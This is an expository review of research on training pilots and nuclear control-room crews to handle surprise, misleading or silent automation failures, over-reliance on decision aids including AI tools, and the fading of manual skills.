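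The United States has a more specific rule, eCFR's *§ 121.423 Pilots*, which dates from November 2013. It requires airline pilots to complete "extended envelope training", meaning practice near and beyond the limits of normal flight. Every 24 months they must fly by hand at very low speed, without reliable airspeed readings, and through an instrument departure and arrival. They must also recover from upsets and from a full stall, whereas older training stopped at the first stall warning. If the aircraft has a stick pusher, which forces the nose down as a stall approaches, they practise with that too. They must practise recovering from a bounced landing every 36 months.

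The training requires a level C or D simulator. As the Flight Safety Foundation reported, many of these at first lacked the data for full stalls and some upset recoveries, and the FAA did not require airlines to comply until 12 March 2019. In the meantime, the agency amended Part 60, its rules for simulators, to cover the new exercises. It then revised its guidance for airlines, *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017), to match. An airline short of suitable simulators can still ask to use another method for up to 12 months at a time.

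The American rule requires training in full stalls and in manual flight without reliable airspeed readings, two gaps that the Air France accident exposed. But it sets no altitude for the airspeed exercise, so an airline could run it just after take-off, as Air France did. The rule also doesn't require any exercise to come as a surprise. For the full stall it requires "instructor-guided hands on experience", which is close to the opposite. That is sensible for a first stall, because pilots need to learn what one feels like before trying to recognise it unprompted. Chen and colleagues note that the FAA does address startle and surprise in its guidance on upset training.

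### The same failure without the warning

In 2013 Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published an experiment on how much advance warning matters. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), they wanted to know whether current training prepared pilots for real emergencies. Eighteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator faced a stall, an engine failure on take-off, and wind shear (a sudden change of wind close to the ground). They met these events both in the form familiar from training and in an unexpected form.

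The pilots handled the familiar versions of the problems well. When the same problems came unexpectedly, they responded more slowly and followed the procedures less correctly, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*. The review adds that these results don't show whether startle or surprise caused the worse performance, because the researchers did not measure heart rate or other bodily responses.

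Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance*, studied how twenty airline pilots recovered from stalls. The pilots first practised in predictable scenarios, then each recovered from one expected and one unexpected stall. They had significantly more trouble following parts of the standard recovery procedure when the stall surprised them. Every pilot flew both versions, so a difference in skill between groups cannot explain the result.

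Both experiments suggest that an announced exercise overestimates how well a pilot will perform when something unexpected happens in flight. The real gap is probably larger than the measured one, because even the "surprised" pilots knew they were in a simulator and taking part in an experiment. Neither experiment compared training methods, though, so on their own they provide little evidence about how to narrow the gap.

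### Varied practice against predictable practice

Researchers in Delft tested one possible solution in 2018, again with twenty airline pilots. They simulated a Piper Seneca, a light twin-propeller aircraft largely unfamiliar to the pilots. With one engine out and the other at high power, the controls are too weak to hold the aircraft straight below about 80 knots, and adding power makes this harder.

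Each pilot practised for about half an hour, in 14 short runs. Six were take-offs with an engine failure, four were low passes over the runway with a faulty rudder, and four were low passes with a failed engine. Ten pilots practised with predictable failures. The researchers told them what would fail and how to respond, and they finished all the runs of one type before starting the next. The other ten knew only that something would fail. The researchers mixed up the types of run for this group and varied the wind, the moment of failure and which engine failed. These pilots got the explanation after their first attempt at each pair of runs.

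The varied group took longer to identify the failures during practice. An instructor who judged the two methods by how well the session went would probably have chosen the predictable one.

The main test combined two faults that the pilots had practised only separately. At a different airport, the right engine gradually lost power after the start of the take-off run, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots in the varied group landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the predictable group. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four lost control and four landed somewhere else. As the aircraft slowed to 80 knots, the varied group averaged 19% of full throttle on the good engine, and the predictable group averaged 56%.

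If the type of practice made no difference, a split at least this uneven would come up only about once in 180 such experiments. So the effect is probably real, but with ten pilots in each group its size is very uncertain.

The test also came straight after the practice. Airline pilots may wait six months between simulator sessions, and an emergency may come years later or never. The effects of varied practice could well last longer than those of predictable practice, but this experiment didn't test that.

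The new problem was also closely related to the old ones, since it required the same understanding of uneven thrust, applied to a new combination of faults. The pilots faced an unrelated problem as well, a speed display that drifted further and further below the true speed. On average, the varied group identified it after 118 seconds and the predictable group after 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had included this problem mainly to check that the two groups were equally good to begin with, so the result is weak evidence either way. *Startle and Surprise Intervention Training*, a later Delft thesis, similarly states that variety helps with surprises related to the training, but that how to train for unrelated ones remains an open question.

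Some of the varied group's advantage may have come from having already met the fault used in the main test, a right-engine failure, in the air, and less from variety itself. The varied group had flown with each engine out during practice. The predictable group had kept flying only after left-engine failures, because their right-engine failures had always come during take-offs they had to abandon. In the main test, two pilots in the predictable group adjusted the throttles only in the wrong direction. Three pilots in the varied group had also briefly lost control in roll during practice, which must have taught them something about the limit, but the result holds without them.

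The practical lesson for airlines is still fairly clear. If pilots need to understand a principle, such as how a dead engine affects the controls at low speed, the instructor should vary the cases and say less in advance. This takes no extra simulator time, since both groups flew for about half an hour. The experiment does not show that a pilot who has practised varied engine failures will do better with a false speed reading. It also does not test the way evidence-based training groups failures, because all the pilots practised the same types.

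### Teaching pilots to steady themselves

Another approach is to teach a routine for the moment of surprise, whatever its cause. NLR and KLM called theirs "Unload, Roll, Power". To unload, pilots sit back, breathe deeply and check on their colleague. In the second step, they say aloud what they see and hear, without yet interpreting it. They start deciding what to do only after that. The training took about three hours, partly in a classroom and partly in a simulator.

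The clearest improvement was in the second step, calling out observations before interpreting them. Before any training, 8 of 19 pilots did this. After the classroom session 13 did, and 16 did by the end. But the project had no comparison group of untrained pilots, and each test used a different failure: an electrical fault, then a loss of cabin pressure with an engine failure, then a lightning strike. Calling out observations may be easier in some failures than in others. Calmness did not improve. Of the same 19 pilots, 17 stayed calm in the first test and 15 in the last.

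Pilots began to drop other parts of the routine during the session. Among 36 pilots, 24 used the deep breathing after the classroom lesson, but only 18 did at the end of the simulator training. About two months later, 18 pilots answered a questionnaire. Half of them had experienced a startling or surprising event since the course, and only one had used the routine to control their emotions during such an event. Seven had used it in other circumstances and found it calming.

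*The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* (Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues, 2020) reports a controlled trial with 24 airline pilots. All of them heard the same briefing on startle and surprise and flew practice scenarios with the same faults, but only twelve learned a procedure called COOL (calm down, observe, outline the problem, lead). All 24 then faced four new problems, and the researchers checked their flying against a list of sensible responses.

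| Average share of sensible responses | With COOL | Without COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |
| Diagnosis | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions | 60% | 34% |

The procedure improved later decisions but made the immediate flying worse. In one scenario, heavy cargo slid towards the tail and the nose pitched up violently. Recordings survived for eight of the COOL pilots who let the nose rise too far, and five of those eight started reading out their instruments before bringing it back down. The researchers had told them beforehand that controlling the aircraft always came first.

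No pilot in either group worked out that the cargo had moved, but the COOL pilots tended to take more precautions that would make a mistake less dangerous, such as flying higher or setting the flaps early. People can apparently make better decisions about a problem without understanding it better. This is encouraging because crews have often failed to find the true cause.

A later version put the steps in a safer order: aviate, breathe, check. *Training Startle and Surprise Management On The Flight Deck* reports a trial of this version with 25 pilots, which found no significant effect on flying, stress or mental effort. The trial may have been too small to detect one. With 12 or 13 pilots in each group, the true difference would have to be at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The pilots were, however, more likely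 to use this version after a sudden upset than the earlier pilots had been to use COOL.

Some airline pilots already use a routine of this kind in service. *Recovery from startle and surprise* reports a survey of 239 of them about one called the Reset Method. Overall, the pilots felt that it prepared them mentally and reduced their stress. One reason they gave for skipping it was the urge to act quickly, which the method is meant to control. The survey covers pilots' opinions of the method, and there is still no good measurement of whether it makes them fly better in a real emergency.

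### The case for drilling a few fixed actions

A reasonable argument against this variety is that a startled pilot has less attention to spare, and an action drilled until it is automatic needs very little. Practising unusual combinations of faults also leaves less time to drill the few responses that pilots must get right immediately. The COOL trial partly supports this argument, since the pilots with an extra thinking routine did worse at the urgent part of the job.

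In *Solving the brittleness problem*, Mohrmann (2026) accepts that memorised actions and checklists have worked very well where the situation is clear. But he argues that crews conditioned to recognise a problem and apply its procedure have nothing to apply when they can't recognise the problem. They then have to build an explanation from raw observations and test it as they go. Mohrmann bases his argument on accidents and earlier research. He doesn't offer a trial of his own solution, a pilot's role that combines applying procedures with building and testing explanations.

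Whether to drill a response depends partly on what happens if the pilot uses it by mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is true, *B* the harm that an immediate response prevents if the warning is true, and *C* the harm it causes if the warning is false. Drilling the response makes sense when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If *C* is a tenth of *B*, drilling makes sense when more than about one warning in eleven is true.

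Lowering the nose at a stall warning passes this test easily at high altitude, where the pilot has plenty of height to lose. It also leaves the pilot free to think afterwards. In one scenario of the COOL trial, a bird strike set off a false stall warning at 1,500 feet. Of the 24 pilots, 21 lowered the nose as they should, and 22 recognised that the warning was false. Just above the runway, where the Lion Air crew's false warning began, lowering the nose can fail the test because *C* is much larger.

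A fixed action is also less useful if the right version depends on circumstances. The memorised attitude for unreliable airspeed changed with altitude, so pilots had to remember which one applied at the moment when remembering was hardest. Pilots can also carry habits over to the wrong aircraft. In the 2018 experiment, three pilots from the predictable group added power when they lost roll control, which made the problem worse.

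Drilling therefore suits emergencies with a clear signal, a single safe response and little time to think, such as an engine failure just after V1. Varied training suits problems that can look alike but need different responses, as long as the aircraft will stay in the air while the crew identifies the problem. Many emergencies call for a drilled response first and diagnosis second. For example, a crew that loses its speed readings in the cruise should hold a steady attitude and thrust from habit, and only then try to decide which instruments to believe.

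That suggests an order for training. An instructor can announce the first action and have the pilot repeat it until it is automatic, then stop announcing it and vary the problem. When to switch is still a matter of judgement, because the experiments so far have compared groups within a single session. Pilots will also need to keep practising the first action, since manual skills fade without use.

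## Failures that give no alarm, and practice with automation that is wrong

Crews begin a drilled response when they notice a cue, such as an engine failure or a stall warning. A silent failure gives no cue, so people carry on as if everything were working. Practice for silent failures has to teach people to look for problems in a system that has probably been right every time they have checked it.

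### An aid that names the wrong fault

Suppose a nuclear control room has a computer aid that reads the instruments, diagnoses faults and recommends what to do. A tube starts to leak in steam generator 2, one of the large vessels where hot reactor coolant boils a separate supply of water. The aid displays a message that steam generator 1 is leaking and that the crew should isolate it. This is a silent failure, because no alarm sounds and the message looks exactly like the aid's correct ones.

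An operator who isolates generator 1 is following automation that is wrong, which is called a commission error. Missing the leak because the aid displayed nothing would be an omission error. Researchers often call the tendency to make either error automation bias.

Complacency means checking an automatic system less often than its actual reliability warrants. Here, the operator could check the diagnosis by comparing the radiation and water level in the two generators. An operator who never checks may be complacent even when the aid is right and no harm results. Operators may also follow wrong advice after checking it, perhaps because they misread the evidence or trust the aid over their own judgment. An experiment therefore has to measure both what people look at and what they do.

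How much an operator should check an aid of a given reliability depends on the stakes. Let *r* be the share of diagnoses that are right, *d* the chance that a check exposes a wrong one, *L* the harm from acting on a wrong one, and *c* the burden of a check, measured in the same units as *L*. Checking is worthwhile when (1 − *r*)*dL* is greater than *c*. Suppose the aid is right 99 times in 100 and a check exposes 80% of its errors. If the harm from acting on an error is 1,000 times the burden of a check, the expected harm avoided is eight times that burden, and the operator should check every time, even though about 99 checks in 100 will find nothing wrong. If the harm is only 100 times the burden, skipping the check is reasonable and isn't complacency.

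### A valve that the display showed as closed

Simulator runs at Halden, Norway, in 2006 provide some of the clearest evidence on how licensed crews handle misleading indications. The NRC published the results as part of the International HRA Empirical Study, which compared methods for predicting human error with what crews did. Fourteen crews, each with three licensed operators, faced an easy and a hard version of a burst steam generator tube. They had to work out which generator was affected and isolate it to limit the release of radioactive material.

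In the easy version, radiation alarms came on almost at once. In the hard version, a major steam line and the tube broke at nearly the same time. The steam line break shut the reactor down and dominated the early symptoms. The experimenters also disabled the remaining radiation indications on the steam side, which would normally have led crews to the right procedure.

| | Clear indications | Masked indications |
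|---|---|---|
| Average time to isolate the generator | 16 min 10 s | 26 min 54 s |
| Fastest crew | 10 min 23 s | 19 min 59 s |
| Slowest crew | 21 min 52 s | 45 min 27 s |
| Time limit | 20 min | 25 min |
| Crews counted as failing | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

Every crew was slower in the masked version, but all of them eventually found the right generator. Most noticed that its water level was rising, rather than finding it by the usual route in the procedures. The crews normally practised tube ruptures twice a year. Most said afterwards that they had trained on all the events in the masked version, but not on that combination.

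A crew's speed in the clear version poorly predicted its speed in the masked one. The rank correlation between the two comes to about 0.4 (it would be 1 if the crews had finished in the same order both times), and with only 14 crews, even that correlation could be chance. One of the slowest crews in the clear version lost time because it correctly used a new procedure. An instructor who watches crews handle only well-signalled emergencies may not learn which crews will struggle with a masked one.

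The missing radiation readings can't account for all of the extra delay, because the crews also had a second accident to deal with, the broken steam line. A later part of the hard version allows a cleaner comparison. The crews opened a relief valve to lower the reactor's pressure, but when they tried to close it, it stuck about 6% open. The display showed the valve as open to seven crews and as closed to the other seven. The crews had five minutes to stop the leak by closing a second valve, called a block valve.

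All seven crews that saw "open" closed the block valve in time, after an average of 50 seconds, but none of the seven that saw "closed" did. One took just under six minutes, three took between 18 and 33 minutes, and three never closed it. If the display had made no difference, a split this complete would occur in only about one in 1,700 such experiments.

The crews with the false display had other evidence. The tank that collects the valve's discharge was getting hotter and fuller, and the reactor's pressure was recovering more slowly than it should have. But the procedure's next step only required them to check whether the pressure was rising, and for most of these crews it was, so they moved on. The NRC considered it very unlikely that a crew would look beyond the valve's indication within five minutes. That is a fair defence of the crews, who could not cross-check every light in the middle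 of an accident, but it also means that their experience and licences gave them little protection against a believable false reading. The crew at Three Mile Island had faced nearly the same problem 27 years earlier.

The simulator had computer screens, whereas the crews' own control rooms had conventional panels, and the crews had only about eight hours to get used to the screens. This might have slowed them down in general, but it can't easily explain the result for the valve, because both groups used the same screens.

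### True readings with two explanations

Operators can also miss a failure when every instrument is right. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, studied crews at two US plants during their regular retraining. Up to 11 crews at each plant went through two emergencies, giving 38 runs to analyse. The researchers wanted to know whether operators in an emergency need only follow the written procedures or must also work out for themselves what is happening.

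In one of the emergencies, the plant lost the water supply to its steam generators, and the reactor cooled down as the crew tried to restore the supply. A relief valve was also leaking. Cooling lowers the reactor's pressure because the water in it shrinks, and a leak lowers the pressure too. Since the cooling was a real cause of the falling pressure, the crew might not look for another. To find the leak, they had to conclude that the cooling could not account for everything they saw.

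Most crews managed this, but in one version, two crews dealing with a leaking valve at first blamed the cooling and decided against starting the emergency cooling system. In every scenario, at least one crew, or roughly 10%, had difficulty finding the source of the problem and taking the right action. That percentage is very rough because there were so few crews, and the researchers chose difficult scenarios, so it doesn't show how often crews would fail in real emergencies.

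The procedures were sometimes wrong. At one plant, crews that had restored the water supply had to return to an earlier procedure, and some of its steps would have cut the supply off again. Most crews recognised those steps didn't fit and skipped them. At the other plant, the procedure allowed the crew to start a safety system at their own discretion if conditions got worse. Most crews did not realise they had this choice, and most waited until they reached explicit instructions. Roth and colleagues concluded that training should explicitly cover diagnosis and planning as well as following procedures. Their study shows why crews need those skills, but it did not test a way of teaching them.

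### Digital systems that fail quietly

More nuclear plants now use digital instruments and controls, which can fail in ways that older ones did not. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) reviews research and real events. It updates a 2010 report, and much of its evidence predates that one. One survey it cites found 385 events involving digital systems in five years of incident reports from US plants, or 8% of the reports.

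Some of the events were silent failures:

- At one plant, the system that lights up alarm windows in the control room locked up. The crew did not notice for more than an hour, until an operator saw an alarm on a printer with no matching window lit.
- At the St. Lucie plant in Florida in June 2006, software calculated the flow of water to the steam generators as slightly lower than it was. The computer used that figure to work out the reactor's power, so the power also looked too low, and an operator raised it above the licensed limit.
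- At a chemical plant, an overloaded computer stopped updating its screens. Operators kept moving valves while they waited for the display to respond, until the valves were fully open or shut and the unit had to make an emergency shutdown.

At St. Lucie, the operator responded correctly to a number that was wrong. In the control room where the alarm system had failed, the crew saw no alarms, just as they would on a quiet shift. They had not been trained to check routinely that the alarm system worked. A regular test would have caught the fault more reliably than asking people to stay alert for it.

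#### Readings that agree because one comes from another

Digital displays often mix measured values with calculated ones. For example, the display for a tank with one pipe in and one pipe out might show the water level, the inflow and the outflow, when the tank has sensors only for the level and the outflow. The computer calculates the inflow from how fast the level is changing. If the level sensor drifts upwards, the display shows a rising level and an inflow greater than the outflow. These readings are consistent with each other, even though nothing in the tank has changed.

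With a third sensor on the inlet pipe, the display would show the level rising even though the flows in and out were equal. That can happen only if something is leaking into the tank or a sensor is wrong, so the operator would have a reason to investigate. In an experiment that the NRC describes, four groups of 11 students ran a simulated pasteurising plant and had to tell faulty sensors from faulty equipment. Each group had either a conventional or a more graphical display, and either a minimal or a full set of sensors. Only the group with the graphical display and the full set of sensors got at least half of its diagnoses right. The group with the graphical display and the minimal set did worst.

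Telling operators to cross-check is therefore not enough. They also need to know which readings are independent, and the plant needs enough sensors to provide them.

#### How crews caught false readings

A small study at Halden, published in 2019, followed two professional crews through five accident scenarios, four of them with missing or incorrect indications. The crews noticed the faults in most of the scenarios. Usually someone pointed out a suspicious reading to the whole crew, who then checked it against other readings. Sometimes an operator noticed that a reading had stayed the same after an action that should have changed it, such as opening a valve. The crews missed faults when they were absorbed in the details of a procedure or in another part of the accident. Bad readings also led them into the wrong procedures. Two crews are too few for statistics, but the study suggests habits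 for crews to practise in training, such as saying a doubt aloud and predicting what a reading should do before touching a control.

The NRC recommends that operators learn how digital systems can fail, how to recognise the signs and how to switch to a backup. It also recommends that they practise with examples of failing automation in the simulator. It bases the recommendation for simulator practice on earlier guidance, and doesn't describe a trial in which crews with this practice did better than crews without it.

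### Does meeting a faulty aid in training change later checking?

Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). Their 24 participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, the aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could be wrong. The researchers then measured how thoroughly participants verified each diagnosis before acting on it, by recording how much of the necessary information they looked at. Late in the experiment, the aid gave a false diagnosis.

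Participants who had met wrong diagnoses from the aid in training checked significantly more than those who had only been warned about its errors, but even they did not check everything they needed to. Some participants followed the false diagnosis, and they tended to be the ones who had checked least.

The experiment gives better evidence about checking than about wrong decisions. With about a dozen people in each group, only a very large difference in how many followed the false diagnosis would have been detectable. Even if nobody in one group had followed it, at least five of the twelve in the other would have had to for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Bahner and her colleagues concluded that the training reduced complacency but might not be enough to prevent it.

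In *Experience of Automation Failures in Training* (2016), Jürgen Sauer, Alain Chavaillaz and David Wastell asked whether the type of error matters. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulated process with an automatic system for repairing faults. The system always worked for one group, detected faults but misdiagnosed them for another, and failed to detect faults at all for the third. A week later, everyone worked for three hours with a system that made both types of error.

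The people who had trained with missed faults were very likely to follow the system when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Perhaps they had learned to watch for faults the system had not announced, and relaxed once it announced one. Across the groups, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did. The training had given the groups different levels of trust in the system, but those differences disappeared during the test.

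So practice with one type of automation error doesn't necessarily protect people against another. The Delft pilots showed a similar pattern, since varied practice helped them with a new problem related to the training but not clearly with an unrelated one. The week's delay makes the 2016 experiment a harder and more realistic test than most in this field, although operators and pilots go months between simulator sessions. The differences in trust faded, which is a reason to judge such training by what people check rather than by how much they say afterwards that they trust the system.

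### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting good advice

Researchers who study AI tools use a related term, over-reliance, for accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, or leaving a task to the tool when a person should do it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust. A programmer who doubts AI-written code but uses it because checking would take too long is over-relying on it if the code is faulty. The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is ignoring correct advice.

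Language models also make errors harder to score. A plant aid that names one fault is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a model's answer can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, and that the model may present made-up information as fluently and confidently as fact. For example, a lawyer may find the argument in an AI-written brief sound and file the brief without noticing that it cites court cases that don't exist.

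General instruction about AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, against about 85% for the others. The language model is now old, but that matters less here than in a test of the model's accuracy, because the trial tested how doctors responded to errors the researchers had written.

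The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat. It also did not test what Bahner and her colleagues tested, because the errors came in the examination, not the training. It is hard to find experiments that expose users of current AI tools to planted errors during training and then test them on new errors weeks later.

Such an experiment would also need to count good advice that people reject. Suppose an AI tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. Before training, its users accept 40 of the wrong answers and reject 10 of the right ones, so they make 50 bad decisions. Training makes them more suspicious, and they now accept only 20 wrong answers but reject 50 right ones. The training has halved over-reliance but increased bad decisions to 70.

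Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the training reduces total harm from 210 units to 150 and is worthwhile. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the training leaves users worse off. The training also becomes less useful as a tool improves, because a better tool gives fewer wrong answers to catch and more right ones to reject by mistake.

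An experiment that tests people only on wrong advice cannot show whether they would also reject correct advice, because someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The Halden relief valve study has the same limitation. It shows that crews missed a false "closed" indication, but not how often crews trained to doubt such indications would waste time checking true ones.

### Licensed crews, students and the meaning of "automation failure"

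Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Halden, and Greg Jamieson, an engineering professor in Toronto, argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023) that much of this research relies on too simple an idea of automation failure. In a typical laboratory experiment, a single automatic function stops or gives a wrong answer, and the participant either notices or doesn't. Real cases are often less clear-cut. On the 737 MAX, the software did what its designers intended, but with data from a bad sensor. On Asiana Flight 214, the automatic throttle worked, but the pilots had set it up wrongly. A researcher could count either case as an automation failure or leave it out.

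The experiment by Sauer and his colleagues gives this criticism some support, because people who had practised with missed faults did badly when the automation gave wrong diagnoses. Practice with one kind of automation failure may not help with another, so a training record that shows only that someone has "experienced automation failure" is little evidence of what that person can handle.

Skraaning and Jamieson also doubt that the results of experiments with students apply to licensed crews. Simpler studies had produced a well-known finding that the more a system automates, the worse people cope when it fails. In an earlier experiment, published in 2019, Skraaning and Jamieson tested this with professional operators in a realistic plant simulator and did not find the same pattern. Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch, Angelia Sebok and Manzey replied that the experiment was not a proper test.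 In their view, it used an unsuitable type of automation, lacked a measure of routine performance, measured situation awareness badly and may have had too few participants to detect the effect. They agreed that researchers should do more work in realistic settings.

The NRC is also cautious about the student experiments in its review. The simulated plants were very simple, with a handful of sensors where a real plant has hundreds. Some experiments added errors to every sensor at once, which is unlikely to happen in a real plant. The students were still learning to run the simulated plants, while licensed operators have years of experience and colleagues who may notice what they miss.

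*Novices as Models of Expert Operators* defends using novices in control room research. It reanalyses data from three NRC studies of how people respond to the workload of common control room tasks, including one with 71 students and one with 18 expert operators. If students and experts find the same tasks demanding, researchers can use students to study far more people at much lower cost. But similar workload doesn't imply that students check readings as well as experts do, because an expert might find a task just as demanding and still know which reading to doubt.

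The Halden valve study is probably the best evidence that professionals can be misled too, because all the crews were licensed and none of those with the false display acted in time. But a valve indicator doesn't offer a diagnosis as an automated aid does, and nobody had trained those crews on false indications beforehand. The experiments by Bahner and Sauer and their colleagues tested training, but not on licensed crews in their own control room. To test whether training helps such crews, researchers could give some of them practice with false valve indications and wrong diagnoses, give others the same amount of ordinary practice, and test both groups months later on a mixture of true and false readings.

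## Keeping the ability to work without the automation

When a crew decides that an automatic system is wrong, someone has to take over its work. That person may not have done the work for months because the system has been doing it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why this is a problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which writers on AI still cite.

### Bainbridge's argument

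Designers automate what they can, partly because they regard people as unreliable. Operators are left with the tasks designers don't know how to automate. They also have to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

Taking over from the automation requires manual control skill. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the automation may control the process like a beginner. A rusty operator also finds it harder to diagnose a fault, because a swing in the process after an adjustment could come from the fault or from the operator's own clumsy correction.

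Operators also need to know how the process behaves, so they can work out what to do in a situation no procedure covers. People build this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. Bainbridge doubted that operators would remember much from classroom lessons without practical exercises.

Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day. But the automation has taken away the easy, frequent work that used to keep them in practice. As it becomes more reliable, they get less practice, which is why Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

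The argument applies only where people have to take over. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and inexpensive to shut down. If a failure develops within seconds, people can't respond in time even with practice, so the plant needs a reliable automatic response. The argument applies to an aircraft in flight because nobody can shut it down and the pilots often have time to act.

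In 1983, many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that automation was "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

### Three abilities that fade at different rates

Working without automation takes at least three abilities: controlling the machine by hand, knowing what to do next, and keeping track of the situation.

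Pilots retain manual control skills longer than they remember procedures. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots in instrument flying and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still read the instruments and work the controls well if they had learned to do so thoroughly, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of which steps they had completed.

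A person's picture of the current situation fades much faster and has to be rebuilt every time. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from automation doesn't get that time. A simulator session can't supply this picture, because the picture depends on what is happening in the plant that day.

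People therefore need a way to stay involved while the automation works. Ong and colleagues suggest having pilots record altitude, fuel and time to destination at regular intervals and compare them with the flight plan. Bainbridge was sceptical of simple logs, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Comparing each number with an expected value should make that harder.

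### What sixteen airline pilots could still do

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested these abilities in 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots who had flown an average of 17,844 hours, 623 of them in the past year. All had trained thoroughly in basic instrument flying early in their careers. Eleven at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay in practice, but only two also switched off the flight director, which shows the pilot what control inputs to make.

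The pilots mostly flew well by hand. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from 1 of 48 assigned altitudes with the autopilot on, and from 5 of 48 when flying by hand, with or without the flight director. Those differences could be due to chance. They had more trouble in the busy climb after an abandoned landing, where they missed 14 of 64 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots.

The researchers then took away the navigation computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons, which none of them still practised. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged, by about two nautical miles or more, where they should abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had read from the chart and said aloud. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error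 of this kind.

Finally, the researchers disabled the warning system and introduced three silent instrument failures.

| Failure | Mentioned a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Pilot's heading display was wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
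| All airspeed displays were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Noticing a problem was not enough. When the altimeter lagged, seven of the eleven pilots who checked the other instruments still left their altitude, as did all five who didn't check. When the airspeeds were false, eight pilots each set off the stall warning at least four times. Pilots who said their airline's training included puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

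About every two minutes, except during the failures, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the navigation computer on, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had let their skills fade by not following what the automation was doing. But easily distracted pilots might make more errors whatever automation they had used.

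The study has no earlier scores for these pilots, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. Each pilot also flew with a colleague who was told not to point out mistakes, whereas a real co-pilot would probably have caught some of them.

Other studies found a greater decline in manual flying skills. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) found that airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot certificate. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

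These results are compatible with Casner's because his team counted only large deviations, while *Flying the Needles* measured how closely pilots followed the approach path. A pilot can become noticeably less precise long before becoming unsafe. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may also differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that assigned some pilots to fly by hand more often.

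### Practice in service and in the simulator

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that isn't feasible. Some operators apparently wanted more manual control. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

Aviation uses both remedies, along with rules on recent experience. Under the general US rules that Casner and colleagues describe, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months. This fits the evidence that mental skills fade faster. But such rules were written for people who stop flying. An airline pilot who flies 600 hours a year easily meets them, yet may have had the autopilot on for nearly all of that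 time. The NRC's minimum number of shifts has a similar weakness, since an operator can complete them without having to take over from an automated system.

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is non-binding guidance, encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights, sometimes for the whole departure and arrival and potentially for the entire flight. Pilots should practise with different combinations of the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight director switched off. The captain decides when this is sensible, considering the weather, traffic, time of day, fatigue and the crew's experience.

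One objection to practising manual flying on passenger flights is that the passengers have not agreed to take part in training. Automation makes routine flying more precise and frees the crew to watch for other problems, so switching it off gives up some safety on that flight for a benefit on later ones. European regulators take this objection more seriously than the FAA does. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), EASA recommends manual flying in training and, "when feasible", in service, but openly disagrees with the FAA about extensive manual flying on normal flights. It wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may fly manually and to write the conditions into their manuals.

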